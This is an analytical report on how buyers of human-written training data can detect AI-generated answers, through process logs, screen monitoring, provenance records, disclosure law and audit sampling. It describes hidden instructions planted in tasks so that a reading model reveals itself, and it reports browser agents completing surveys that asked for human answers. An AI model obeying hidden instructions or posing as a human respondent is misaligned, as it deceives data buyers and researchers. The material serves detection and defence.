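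Typed text is harder to interpret, because the words may come from a chatbot on another screen. Xu and Malkin doubt that people would retype a chatbot's answer, since it would save them no time. That is plausible for their survey, where the median answer from participants not suspected of using AI was 12 words, but less so for purchased answers. At 40 words a minute, a worker can retype a 200-word answer in five minutes. In the invented order, which pays $6 an answer, a worker who spends six minutes prompting and retyping earns $60 an hour, compared with $18 for an honest worker.

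Deletions and pauses might expose some of this copying. People who compose as they type usually stop to think, delete phrases and go back to earlier sentences, while someone copying from a screen has less reason to. Xu and Malkin suggest comparing typing rhythms and counting backspaces, but they did not develop this into a test, and they found nothing suspicious when they looked at keystroke timing. A worker who plans an answer on paper may also type it straight through. A typing record is therefore reasonable evidence that a person typed the text, but much weaker evidence that the same person composed it.

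### Time, clicks and window changes

The time a worker takes is a useful signal only at the extremes. Nobody types 200 words of original prose in 40 seconds, but at ordinary speeds, AI users may be slower or faster than other workers. The participants whom Xu and Malkin suspected of using AI took longer than the rest, whereas in Veselovsky and colleagues' second study, workers who admitted using it took 21.9% less time. Lightly editing a chatbot's answer or switching between windows can use up the time the chatbot saved.

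Window changes are weak evidence of AI use. Xu and Malkin tried a rule that flagged anyone who left the survey page at least as many times as there were open-ended questions. It matched their main method for 79.9% of participants, but the main method had flagged only 46 of 199 people, so a rule that flagged nobody would have matched it for 76.9%. Mouse clicks were no use, averaging 71.8 for suspected AI users and 69.1 for everyone else.

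When the product is a label or a rating, a platform can record little beyond these weak signals, because the worker clicks once and doesn't type or paste anything. A worker who uses a chatbot on a phone doesn't leave the page either. Process data therefore helps least with labels and ratings, which are also the hardest items to check from the delivered data.

### Screens, cameras and faces

Recording the whole screen fills part of this gap. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, since August 2026, a notice for Outlier, the Scale AI platform, has described a tool that takes about one screenshot a minute on monitored projects and sometimes records video. The screenshots can include other tabs, notifications and private messages. At that rate, if a worker has a chatbot on screen for 20 seconds per answer, it would appear in a screenshot for about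 17 of 50 answers. The tool would not capture a chatbot on a second device.

Scale deletes ordinary images after seven days unless it selects them for an investigation, and it can keep video for 90 days. Short retention protects workers, but a buyer whose detector flags data a month after delivery will usually be too late to ask for the images.

Some platforms also watch the worker. Meridial's *Privacy Policy* allows the company to record a contractor's full screen during a task and to use the camera to check identity and presence, including by eye tracking. A worker who keeps glancing away from the screen could be reading a chatbot's answer on a phone, or could be reading handwritten notes or checking on a child.

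Identity checks test only whether the account holder is the person at the computer. Scale AI's *Privacy Policy* (2025) provides for collecting selfies and images of identity documents at sign-up and "at regular intervals thereafter". Repeating the checks matters because people sell verified accounts. An AlgorithmWatch reporter working under a false name paid $70 to a dealer in Outlier accounts, and another source described receiving ten false accounts a day. A later face check can stop a buyer from using such an account, but the rightful owner can pass every check and still paste text from a chatbot.

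### Asking workers not to use AI, and making it harder

A platform can also try to prevent AI use. Veselovsky and colleagues tested this on 23 July 2023 by randomly dividing 720 Prolific workers into nine groups and asking them all to summarise a medical abstract. Some groups received no request about AI, some received an indirect request to summarise the abstract "in your own words", and some received a direct instruction not to use ChatGPT or other AI models, with a warning that the researchers would be monitoring. Within each of these conditions, workers saw one of three versions of the page: an ordinary one, one that showed the abstract as an image so that they couldn't copy its text, or one that disabled copying and pasting.

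The table gives the share of AI use that the detector estimated in each group.

| Request | Ordinary page | Abstract as image | Copying and pasting disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Combining the direct request with either obstacle nearly halved AI use. Each group had about 80 workers, so chance could explain many of the smaller differences. The researchers therefore also estimated each measure's effect across all nine groups. Both obstacles and the direct request had significant effects, but the indirect request did not.

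The measures also made AI use harder to detect. On the ordinary page, the direct request lowered the detector's estimate by less than four percentage points, but the share of workers who admitted to using AI fell from 15.8% to 3.0%. The request seems to have reduced admissions more than AI use. When the researchers also disabled pasting, their strict signs identified no one as using AI. One of those signs, leftover text from ChatGPT's web page, can't appear if the worker can't paste.

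The direct request also slightly lowered the quality of the summaries. The researchers measured quality by how many of the abstract's essential keywords each summary kept, which earlier work had found to match human judgements. The request reduced keyword retention by 5.8%, perhaps because workers became wary of reusing the abstract's wording. Summaries that the detector classed as AI-written kept 40.1% of the keywords, compared with 31.2% for those it classed as human. However, the AI summaries were also much more alike, so a buyer who pays for variety could still prefer the slightly worse human ones.

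Showing text as an image is a much weaker obstacle today, because chatbots can read screenshots. Veselovsky and colleagues note that ChatGPT gained this ability while they were writing up their study. Disabling paste also has side effects. When Xu and Malkin tried it with 51 people on Mechanical Turk, 29.4% gave very poor answers, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policies. In addition, 13.7% of responses lacked the keystroke records that every response in the other groups had, which suggests that some people had interfered with the page.

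Xu and Malkin also asked 50 people on Prolific to agree not to use AI. They suspected none of these people of using it, compared with 4 of 50 who were not asked, but that difference could easily be chance. They still recommend making the request, and leaving paste enabled so that researchers can record it. Their advice seems right for a buyer who intends to check the work. Blocking paste may deter some workers, but it pushes others towards retyping, which leaves a much less useful record.

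### Hidden instructions

A buyer can also put text in a task that a model will read but a person normally won't see, such as white letters on a white background. The text might be an instruction to include an unusual phrase. If the phrase turns up in the answer, a model almost certainly read the task. Xu and Malkin mention anecdotal reports that this method has worked in surveys, but they did not test it. *PhantomLint* (2025) describes a paper whose authors hid an instruction in it to find out whether reviewers were using language models. This example shows that people use the method, but not how often it works.

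A hidden instruction doesn't have to work often if the buyer knows which worker wrote each answer. Suppose each of the four chatbot users in the invented order gives a model 50 tasks with hidden instructions, and the model obeys 5% of the time. If the attempts are independent, each user has a 92% chance of producing the phrase at least once. But the attempts may not be independent. A worker who always uses a model that ignores such instructions, or who always describes the task in their own words, would never produce the phrase.

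Another advantage of hidden instructions is that the buyer often writes the prompts, and so can plant the text without the seller's help and look for the requested phrase in the delivered answers. However, the seller's platform may not preserve the hidden text, and software such as PhantomLint can find it. The absence of the phrase is therefore no evidence that a person wrote the answer.

An honest worker may also come across the instruction. Screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind people, can pick up text that is invisible to others, and a worker who hears an odd request may follow it. The buyer can reduce this risk by addressing the instruction to AI systems and asking the worker for an explanation before treating the phrase as proof.

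### AI agents and platforms' own checks

An AI agent that operates a browser can read the task, fill in the form and submit it. This weakens process data because the usual copying, window switching and pasting may never occur. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin ran three commercial agents, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, through their survey 270 times. Gemini refused every time. When the survey asked for human answers, Claude refused in all 30 attempts, while Perplexity completed 7 of 30. Across all versions of the survey, Perplexity identified itself as an AI in 27 of its 28 completed surveys, and Claude named itself correctly in 33 of 35.

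For now, a plain question about AI use can catch some agents. This works only if the agent answers truthfully, and a worker may choose one that is less likely to do so. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026) tested agents against eighteen checks, and its results give buyers less reason to rely on any fixed set of checks. The agents Xu and Malkin tested also left unusual input records, but a software change could remove those at any time.

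Platforms have responded with their own authenticity checks, including one from Prolific that researchers can add to a survey. Xu and Malkin mention this check but did not evaluate it. Prolific's agent-detection tool made no mistakes in the company's own trial, but the 124 surveys completed by people were too few to rule out a false positive rate of 2.4%. At that rate, the tool would flag nearly five of the 196 honest workers in the invented order, more than the number of chatbot users. The trial also tested only whether the tool could detect surveys completed by AI, so it is not evidence that the tool catches a person who copies a chatbot's answers by hand.

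A simpler check tests only whether a person is present. *Dynamic Optical Test for Bot Identification (DOT-BI)* (2025) describes a short visual test in which respondents report a hidden value. Of 182 managers recruited through Prolific, 181 answered correctly, in an average of 10.7 seconds, so few honest people would fail it. The test also needs no image of anyone's face. But a person can pass it and then let a chatbot do the work.

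### The complaints against Outlier

On 27 October 2026 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI over the Outlier platform under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. It filed two in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands. In *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, noyb says more than 900,000 people work through the platform, but each complaint is on behalf of one worker.

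According to Rijo's *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (2026), the complaints mainly allege that Outlier runs advertising and analytics trackers while people work, requires repeated face checks through a company called Persona, and left workers' requests for their own data unanswered. According to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026), the French complaint alleges that a tool called Fullstory logged cursor activity and keyboard input, and a Dutch worker's network records from May 2026 allegedly show connections to LinkedIn and Google, among others. Popular AI adds that researchers said they could reconstruct a replay of a work session from the activity records.

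Scale called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate" the next day. It said it discloses its practices, contributors consent to them, and it needs the tools to prevent fraud, protect clients' confidential information and pay people correctly. It also said that contributors switch on the separate screen-recording tool themselves. But Popular AI reports that Scale's own notice bases screen monitoring on the company's "legitimate interests", a legal ground separate from consent that requires weighing a company's needs against people's rights. Workers may refuse, but then they can't do paid sessions on projects that require monitoring.

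No regulator had ruled when Rijo reported on 28 October, and no decision appears to have become public since. Scale has no main establishment in the EU, so no single authority leads the case, and the four regulators could reach different conclusions.

A ruling against Scale wouldn't necessarily stop sellers from collecting process data. A seller could stop sending details of someone's work to an advertising network without losing any evidence of who wrote an answer. Face checks and keyboard logs are harder cases because they help prevent fraud. Outside sharing also extends well beyond one company. Researchers at Northeastern University tested nine workplace-monitoring platforms and found that all nine passed identifying details, such as names and email addresses, to third parties.

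### When the record accuses the wrong person

Process data can be repeatedly wrong about the same person because of that person's habits. Suppose 5% of the 196 honest workers in the invented order write in a word processor and paste in their answers. A rule that flags anyone who pastes every answer would flag about ten honest workers along with the four chatbot users. Checking more answers wouldn't help, because those ten honest workers paste every time. Telling workers in advance to write in the form would prevent most of these mistakes, and a worker who forgot could offer the document's editing history.

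Under Outlier's notice, automated flags can lead to a suspended account or withheld pay, and in serious cases a single image may be enough. *Is Outlier AI a Scam*, a blog post by DeleteMe, which sells privacy services, finds no clear way in Outlier's terms to appeal a refusal to pay. Velutharambath and colleagues worry about researchers penalising crowd workers on unreliable signals. The same concern applies here, with more money at stake.

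A fair appeal requires the worker to see the evidence. One image of a chatbot window could mean that the worker copied an answer, or that they had left a tab open from the night before. The images from the following minutes might settle it, so a seller that keeps the suspicious image and deletes the rest after a week may destroy the worker's defence. The seller should preserve the whole session as soon as it makes an accusation, and have a person review it before stopping payment. In Europe, the right to request one's own data could also help an accused worker, so the allegation that such requests went unanswered bears on whether workers can defend themselves.

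### Collecting less

A platform can answer many of these questions without keeping recordings. For each answer a worker submits, it could store the number of characters typed, deleted and pasted, the length of the longest paste, the active time and the number of window changes. A 1,200-character answer with 1,350 characters typed, 150 deleted and none pasted looks very different from one that arrived in a single paste. The platform could calculate these totals in the worker's browser and never store the individual keystrokes. Such a summary is also easier to pass to a buyer than a video of someone's screen.

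The summary loses some evidence that could help either side, such as the words "Ask ChatGPT" in a paste or proof that the pasted text came from the worker's own draft. One compromise is to keep the detailed log of the task form for a few weeks, let only a small group of reviewers open it, and then delete it unless the seller or the worker asks to preserve it. The log would cover only the form, not the worker's email or bank account.

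For high-value work, Xu and Malkin suggest locked-down browsers like those some universities use for exams, and screen recording as a last resort. A seller could record only a random tenth of sessions and tell workers when recording is on. Some workers would stop using a chatbot just for those sessions, so the seller could look for a difference in style between their recorded and unrecorded answers. For a worker who wrote 50 answers, that would mean comparing about five with the other 45.

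## Records that trace each item to its maker

A buyer can use typing totals and screen recordings only if it can match them to the right answers. A provenance record attached to each answer makes this possible. A cryptographic signature can show that nobody has changed the record since it was signed, but it can't show that the record was true. The main documentation schemes were not designed to track AI use answer by answer, and the disclosure laws in the EU and California apply to companies that make AI models, not to those that only sell data.

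### What a record should contain

Each item's record should include a worker number that stays the same throughout the order, so that the buyer can count suspicious answers per person. It should also identify the subcontractor, because a subcontractor that fills a quota with AI text may spread it over many accounts. The record should include the version of the instructions too, because rules can change during an order. If the seller allowed machine translation in September and banned it in October, the buyer should judge a September answer by the September rules.

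The table shows an invented example of the record for answer 4,172 in an order of 10,000 answers. The last column matters because the platform measured some entries, while others are only what someone reported.

| Field | Entry | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Prompt 4,172, instructions version 3 | Seller |
| Worker | W-088 | Platform account |
| Subcontractor | S-2 | Seller |
| Time | 14 October 2026, 09:12 to 09:34, 20 minutes active | Platform clock |
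| Tools allowed | Spell-checker | Contract |
| Tools used | Spell-checker, no AI model | Worker's declaration |
| Typing | 1,350 characters typed, 150 deleted, none pasted | Platform log |
| Text as submitted | 1,200 characters, fingerprint 5e81… | Calculated from the text |
| Review | R-014 replaced 18 characters with 24 on 15 October | Platform log |
| Text as delivered | 1,206 characters, fingerprint c07d… | Calculated from the text |
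| Process data | Form log 88-4172, kept until 14 January 2027 | Platform |
| Signatures | Worker, platform, reviewer, seller | Each signer's key |

The buyer can check some entries against each other without asking anyone. The number of characters typed, minus the number deleted, should equal the length of the submitted text, as it does here. W-088 should not have two tasks open at once, or more than 24 hours of active time in a day. These checks would expose careless forgery, but a seller could easily write a script to generate consistent false records.

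The entry for tools used matters most to the buyer but is the least reliable. The platform can detect text pasted into the form but not the use of a chatbot on a phone, so an entry of "no AI model" depends on the worker's declaration. That entry is still more useful than a blank, which could mean that the worker used no AI or that nobody asked.

### Fingerprints, signatures and logs

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of characters. With the widely used SHA-256 function, "hello" gives a string that starts with 2cf24dba, while "Hello" gives one that starts with 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different texts with the same SHA-256 hash, so if the hash of answer 4,172 matches the one in the record, the buyer has the text that the record describes. Software that replaces straight quotation marks with curly ones will also change the hash, so the buyer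 and seller must agree on an exact format.

A hash doesn't hide a short label. If the only choices are A and B, anyone can hash both and see which one matches. The platform can prevent this by adding a long random number to each label before hashing it and keeping that number in the private record.

A digital signature is evidence of who vouched for a record. The signer has a private key, which must stay secret, and a public key, which anyone can use to check signatures. Software hashes the record and uses the private key to calculate a signature from the hash. If someone later changes "1,350 characters typed" to "1,400", the signature no longer matches. A valid signature shows only that someone with access to the private key signed the record.

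Signatures alone don't prevent backdating, because a seller can sign a record today and date it last month. A time-stamped log makes this harder. The platform hashes each new record, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, remains. With 10,000 records this takes 14 rounds, and 14 hashes are enough to prove that a particular record is in the log. The platform can send a new root to the buyer every hour, or have an independent service sign it with the time.

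Suppose a subcontractor is 300 answers short on Thursday night, so it generates them with a model and backdates them over the previous three weeks. It can't add them to the log roots the buyer already holds, so the log will show 300 records arriving at the last minute. A subcontractor that plans ahead can avoid this by logging false records on a believable schedule, because a time stamp proves only that a record existed by a certain time, not that anyone did the work at the time recorded.

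### One answer from worker to buyer

At 09:12 on 14 October, worker W-088 opens prompt 4,172, and the platform records the version of the instructions. At 09:34 the worker declares that no AI model was involved and submits the answer. Software on the worker's computer hashes the 1,200-character answer and signs the hash together with the declaration. The platform adds the times and typing totals and signs the result. At 10:00 it adds the record to the log and sends the buyer the log's new root.

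The next day, reviewer R-014 corrects a wrong date in the answer. The text no longer matches its first fingerprint, so the platform calculates a second one, and the reviewer signs a new log entry describing the change. Without that entry, an honest correction would look like tampering. The size of the edit also matters, because if a model had written the first version and a person had only approved it, the form log might show 1,200 characters entered at once and 24 typed.

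The seller then adds the subcontractor's code and signs a list of all 10,000 delivered answers. The buyer recalculates the fingerprint of answer 4,172, checks the four signatures, and confirms that both log entries match the roots it received in October. If the log also covers rejected answers, the buyer can count the submissions the seller removed, which do not appear in the delivery.

All of these checks would also succeed if W-088 had copied the answer from a phone. The signatures prove that someone with W-088's key declared that no AI was involved, that the platform vouched for the typing totals, and that nobody has altered either statement. They don't prove that W-088 thought of the sentences. They may not prove that four parties vouched for the record either, because a seller that creates and keeps its workers' keys can sign as any worker. A worker who sells an account can also hand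 over the key.

A supplier can also keep good records while committing fraud. Op4G gave an ID number to each person who faked its surveys, and it could have signed a record for every false response. Those signatures would not have warned its clients, though they would have made it harder for the company to deny what it had told them.

Records also make a recall possible, which is a more dependable benefit. If the seller dismisses W-088 in March for using a chatbot, the developer can find all 50 of that worker's answers and leave them out of future training, provided it kept the worker numbers attached when it merged the delivery with other data. Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Data Trail*, note that a trained model's parameters don't link back to its training data by default. Removing the answers' influence from a model already trained on them is also difficult.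 Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken*, report that methods for making a model "unlearn" data often fail to remove it fully or damage the model in other ways.

### What existing schemes record about AI use

In 2024, Longpre and colleagues found partial systems for tracing data but no complete one. The main schemes and proposals differ most in how much data one record covers and in who vouches for it.

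| Scheme | What one record covers | What it can record about AI use | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | A dataset | How people or software collected the data | The dataset's creator |
| Data and Trust Alliance standards | A dataset | The method that produced the data | The company that issues the dataset |
| C2PA content credentials | A file | Whether AI made or edited the content | The holder of the signing key |
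| Worker attestations (proposed) | A contribution | Whatever the worker declares | The worker or a guild |
| Watermarks on genuine data (proposed) | A text or dataset | Only that someone marked it as genuine | Whoever adds the mark |

A datasheet is a document that answers a standard list of questions about a dataset. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the format in 2018, before chatbots were common. Their questions cover who collected the data and what those people earned, but not whether workers secretly used AI. The Data and Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, has standards that record similar information in machine-readable fields. Both schemes describe the dataset as a whole, so a seller could state that contractors wrote the answers in the invented order without identifying the 2% they didn't write.

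C2PA content credentials are signed statements about a file's history, in a format developed by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. According to Longpre and colleagues, images, video, audio and some kinds of document can include these credentials in a way that makes tampering evident. They help less with purchased writing, because when a worker pastes a chatbot's text into a task form, the credentials aren't copied with it. A seller could still use the format for its own records. Data Leverage, a blog about data markets, points out that C2PA already supports signed records for training datasets.

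The blog Data Leverage proposes that people who contribute data sign attestations about it. In its example, a doctor attests to having written a textbook chapter and agreed to its use in training. A buyer worried about chatbots would also want an explicit statement about AI use. The blog also suggests that guilds of workers could sell attested data on their members' behalf, and expects this to encourage members to keep up their expertise and avoid relying too much on AI. A guild of physicians might well guard its reputation more carefully than an anonymous contractor does, but it would also earn money from each sale, and it can't see its members' screens any better than a seller can.

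*We Need Improved Data Curation and Attribution in AI for Scientific Discovery* (Graziani, Foncubierta and colleagues, 2025) proposes watermarking genuine data because synthetic data is difficult to recognise afterwards. The researchers trained classifiers to separate real from generated scientific data, and these reached a balanced accuracy of 65.9% for scientific text and 85.5% for infrared spectra, compared with 50% for guessing. They estimate that watermarking less than half of each year's new real-world data could help keep models robust. This estimate assumes that a suitable watermarking system exists, and it relies on a fairly loose statistical fit (an R² of 0.59).

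Watermarking data as genuine is more promising for laboratory instruments, which could mark measurements as they make them, than for purchased writing. A platform that marked every submitted answer as human would also mark answers written by chatbots. To avoid this, someone would first have to establish who wrote each answer, which is what the buyer hoped the watermark would show.

Even simple documentation is often missing. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites an analysis which found that only 44.2% of models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, had a page documenting them. In January 2025, Graziani and colleagues looked for synthetic data on Hugging Face and on Zenodo, a research archive. They could identify only 0.46% of the data on Hugging Face and 1.84% on Zenodo as synthetic, but both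 figures are probably too low because uploaders often don't tag synthetic data. In April 2026, Data Leverage still described the dataset details that developers publish with their models as extremely short and vague. All this evidence concerns public documentation, and sellers may give customers better records in private.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain. The duty began on 2 August 2025 for new models, and providers of older ones have until 2 August 2027. Since August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce it with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

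A developer in the EU would probably report the invented order under "Other sources of data". That section's examples include datasets labelled by people the provider commissioned and human-generated data for reinforcement learning. The developer would have to describe the data but would not have to name the seller. If it bought a private dataset ready-made, it would have to name the dataset only if it was publicly known. Otherwise, a general description is enough, covering details such as the language and whether the content is synthetic.

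The template's section on synthetic data covers data created by the provider, or on its behalf, to train a model on another model's output. The provider must name the generating model if it is on the market, and otherwise give some information about it. The 200 AI answers don't fit this section well, because the developer ordered human writing. Copied labels fit even less well, since the section excludes the use of AI to "clean or enrich data". A developer that discovered the AI answers should arguably mention them, because the Commission expects accurate reporting in good faith. But the template doesn't require developers to search for such answers or report the exact mix of sources, so the AI-made share need not appear anywhere.

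Compliance was slow at first. In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues found only five summaries, none of them from the six leading developers they had searched first, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. One of the five, for Microsoft's Phi-4, was not labeled as the required summary and scored 33% for transparency. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reports that 39 summaries had been assessed and 20 were missing when enforcement began. The Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* has since put the number of summaries at 80 and reports that the AI Office is investigating compliance. These assessments grade the summaries themselves, so a high grade is not evidence that people wrote the data described as human.

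California's AB 2013 has applied since 1 January 2026. Under section 3111 of the California Civil Code, developers of generative AI systems available to Californians must post a high-level summary of their datasets. The summary must cover the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developer purchased or licensed them, and whether it used synthetic data generation in developing the system. The law is broader than the EU template in that its definition of training, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), includes testing and validation. The summary should therefore cover purchased test sets as well.

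The law defines synthetic data generation as using "seed data" to create artificial data that shares some of the seed data's statistical characteristics. A worker who pastes a prompt into a chatbot isn't obviously doing that. The question also covers the whole system, so a developer that openly uses synthetic data elsewhere would answer yes whether or not its purchased human data was genuine.

The published summaries are correspondingly broad. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's summary groups its data into public material, data from partnerships, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. A reader can't tell which companies supplied the human trainers or how anyone checked their work.

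xAI, the developer of the Grok models, is challenging AB 2013 in court, so the law's future is uncertain. A federal judge refused to block enforcement against the company in March 2026, but Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* notes that he did not decide whether the law is constitutional. An appeals court heard arguments on 18 November and had published no decision by 28 November, so the duty remains in force. AB 2013 sets no penalties of its own, and Popular AI identifies California's Unfair Competition Law as the likely route for enforcement.

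Neither law requires a company that only sells data to document it. The EU requirement applies to providers of general-purpose models, and California defines a developer as someone who makes or substantially modifies an AI system for public use. The laws may still affect sellers indirectly, because developers need information from them to complete their summaries. Acquisitions could also increase demand for records. Mayer Brown's *Synthetic Data as a Deal Asset* (2026) advises anyone buying an AI company to ask what proportion of its training data is synthetic and to trace that data to its origins, but a developer without records from its sellers can report only what it ordered.

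### Privacy, secrecy and cost

Sellers have a reasonable privacy objection to detailed records. A stable worker number lets a buyer build a profile of someone's working hours, speed and writing style, and possibly identify the person. Hashing an email address would be a poor way to create the number, since anyone with a list of addresses could hash them all and find the match. A random number is safer, and the seller can give the same worker a different one for each buyer. Two buyers could then no longer discover that one account had supposedly worked 15 hours for each of them on the same day, but an independent auditor with access to both sets of numbers could.

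The seller can also keep the detailed process data on the platform and send only totals and a link, which would avoid giving the buyer the kind of keyboard and screen data at issue in the complaints about Outlier. A permanent log can also omit personal details. If it stores only hashes, each computed from a worker's record and a random number, the seller can delete the record and the number, and the remaining hash will reveal almost nothing.

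Trade secrets are a weaker reason to refuse. A seller may fear that a buyer who learns the names of its subcontractors will hire them directly, but codes like S-2 let the buyer compare subcontractors without knowing who they are. xAI has argued that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It also claimed that disclosure would amount to taking its property, but the court found this claim too abstract, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. That dispute concerns publication, whereas a seller can show records to one customer under a confidentiality agreement. Mayer Brown lists such agreements among the reasonable steps that help preserve a trade secret.

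Data Leverage accepts that attestation would make data more expensive. Most of the extra cost would probably come from people's time and building the software, since a computer can hash and sign 10,000 records very quickly. If workers in the invented order spent 15 seconds per answer declaring which tools they had used, at $18 an hour, the declarations for all 10,000 answers would cost $750. Software that cost $50,000 to build would add 50% to the price of this order if the seller charged it all to this one order, but only 0.5% if the seller spread it over a hundred orders of the same size. A small subcontractor that manages its work by email would find the expense much harder to cover.

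A buyer may find these records worth the extra cost just for the ability to recall one maker's items. But they don't distinguish honest sellers from dishonest ones, because a false record is as easy to sign as a true one. A seller that generates answers with a model can also generate believable typing totals. Catching this requires comparing the records with evidence the seller did not write, such as bank payments or an interview with the person listed as W-088.

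## Auditing the seller and enforcing the result

An auditor can check a random sample of a seller's records against bank payments and interviews with the workers. This works well for catching a seller who invents work, but less well for catching real workers who use chatbots. Even a good audit changes little unless the contract makes the seller pay heavily for failing it.

### Carrying out the audit

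The auditor first draws items at random from the finished delivery. The seller should know that audits happen, but not which deliveries or items the auditor will pick, because advance notice would give the seller time to alter its records. In the invented order, the auditor might draw 149 of the 10,000 answers on the day they arrive and give the seller 48 hours to produce the records for each.

The contract should specify how missing records will be treated. If they count in the seller's favour, a seller with something to hide has a reason not to keep them. Similarly, DeMatteis, Young and colleagues (2020) note in *Falsification in Surveys*, a report for two American associations of pollsters and statisticians, that an interviewer who rarely writes down phone numbers may be trying to prevent follow-up calls.

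The auditor then compares the records with payments. A subcontractor that owes its workers $6 per answer and delivers 2,000 answers should have paid them $12,000. If its bank statements show $10,200, it paid nobody for 300 of the answers, and a model may have written them. Login records can also reveal shared accounts, since an account that logs in from Nairobi and an hour later from Manila probably has two users. But neither check would catch the four chatbot users in the invented order, who logged in normally and collected their pay.

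Next, the auditor contacts the people who supposedly wrote the sampled answers. If the seller passes on the messages, it could have an employee reply, so the auditor needs the workers' own contact details and should match them to the names on the bank payments. The auditor can then show each worker five answers to similar prompts, including the one credited to them, and ask which is theirs. Someone who has never seen the answer will pick it about one time in five. The test helps to find answers that a subcontractor generated and credited to real people, but a worker who pasted in a chatbot's answer may well recognise it.

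To catch that worker, the auditor can ask how they arrived at the answer. A tax adviser who wrote about an exemption should be able to say why it applies and what would change if the client moved abroad. The auditor can also have the worker answer a similar prompt on a video call with a shared screen and compare the two answers. Both tests can mislead, because an expert who used a chatbot to save time may explain its answer well, and an honest worker may be nervous or may have forgotten one answer out of 50. After a bad interview, the auditor should look at more of that worker's answers before deciding. The auditor should also pay for the worker's time, which is $9 for half an hour at $18 an hour.

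Having workers repeat their work under supervision is much less useful for ratings. Suppose an honest worker agrees with their own earlier ratings 80% of the time, and people agree with a chatbot's ratings 75% of the time. If the auditor has each worker redo 20 ratings, an honest worker will match about 16 of the originals, and one who copied the chatbot will match about 15. Even 200 repeated ratings would not reliably distinguish the two.

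### Calling people back in survey research

Survey organisations have dealt for decades with interviewers who fill in questionnaires themselves instead of visiting households. They usually check by contacting the household again and asking whether the interview took place. DeMatteis and colleagues report that organisations typically re-contact 5% to 15% of the sample. The US Census Bureau aims to do so within two weeks, before people forget.

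In Census Bureau surveys from 1982 to 1987, re-contact confirmed 83% of suspected cases of falsification. Falsification rates ranged from 0.4% to 6.5% across the surveys. These figures include only falsification that the checks found, and re-contact misses some cases. In a 1969 study, 14 of 100 people who had not been interviewed said they had been.

Auditors can catch far more cheating by targeting suspicious workers. In a 1999 comparison, random re-contact found one dishonest interviewer in 1,706 cases. When researchers picked interviewers with unusual results, such as many homes reported as vacant, they found ten in 1,737 cases. A buyer could similarly start with workers whose answers a detector often flags. The auditor also needs a random sample, because a sample of suspicious workers can't be used to estimate α for the whole delivery.

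Cheap checks can do much of this selection. In *How to get better survey data more efficiently*, Cohen and Warner (2020) found that a small set of automated and human checks could recover the final sample that full quality control had produced in a large survey of the Americas. There is less evidence on what prevents falsification. Of the 14 survey organisations that answered questions from DeMatteis and colleagues, few seemed to have formally evaluated their methods, and none had tested them in an experiment.

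Re-contact is weaker evidence for purchased data than for surveys. A survey respondent usually has no reason to protect the interviewer, but the worker who supposedly wrote an answer is also the person under suspicion. Workers have little to lose by saying they never saw an answer, but they could lose their pay if they admit they used a chatbot to write it.

Survey researchers have also checked the data itself for invented interviews. In *Don't Get Duped*, Kuriakose and Robbins looked for respondents whose answers nearly matched someone else's, because a person faking interviews may copy a real one and change a few answers. They treated a match on more than 85% of questions as suspicious, and a survey as probably falsified if more than 5% of its respondents had such a match. Nearly one in five of the surveys they examined failed this test. Good Authority's *Can you trust international surveys*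 reports that the failure rate was 5% in rich countries and 26% elsewhere.

*Evaluating a New Proposal for Detecting Data Falsification in Surveys* (Simmons, Mercer and colleagues, 2016) objects that the threshold rests partly on simulations in which both answers to every question were apparently equally likely. Real questions often have a popular answer. If 90% of people give the same answer to each of 100 yes/no questions, two honest respondents will agree on more than 85 of them about 18% of the time. In a survey of 1,000 people, nearly everyone would have a suspicious match. The threshold also flagged high-quality US surveys that nobody suspected of falsification.

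Simmons and colleagues' objection to a single threshold is convincing, even though they worked for the Pew Research Center, which runs international surveys and so had a stake in the dispute. In Good Authority's *Yes, you can trust international surveys. Mostly* (2016), Robbins continued to defend near matches as a warning sign. Near matches can still help an auditor decide whom to call.

The same problem would arise with purchased labels. Two honest workers who each label 5% of comments toxic must agree on at least 90% of the comments, so an 85% agreement threshold would flag both. Near-identical long answers are much more suspicious because people rarely choose the same words. However, a chatbot can also word its answer differently each time.

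### How many items to check

If the auditor checks k items drawn at random, the chance that all of them are human-made is (1 − α)^k. The chance of finding at least one AI-made item is therefore

1 − (1 − α)^k

The auditor needs 149 checks for a 95% chance of detection when α is 2%, and 59 when α is 5%. The size of the delivery hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample.

This assumes that the auditor recognises every AI-made item in the sample. If the auditor recognises only 60% of them, α in the formula becomes 0.6α, and the 2% case needs 249 checks.

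| AI-made share | Checks needed if the auditor recognises every AI-made item | Checks needed if the auditor recognises 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 99 |
| 2% | 149 | 249 |
| 1% | 299 | 498 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 998 |

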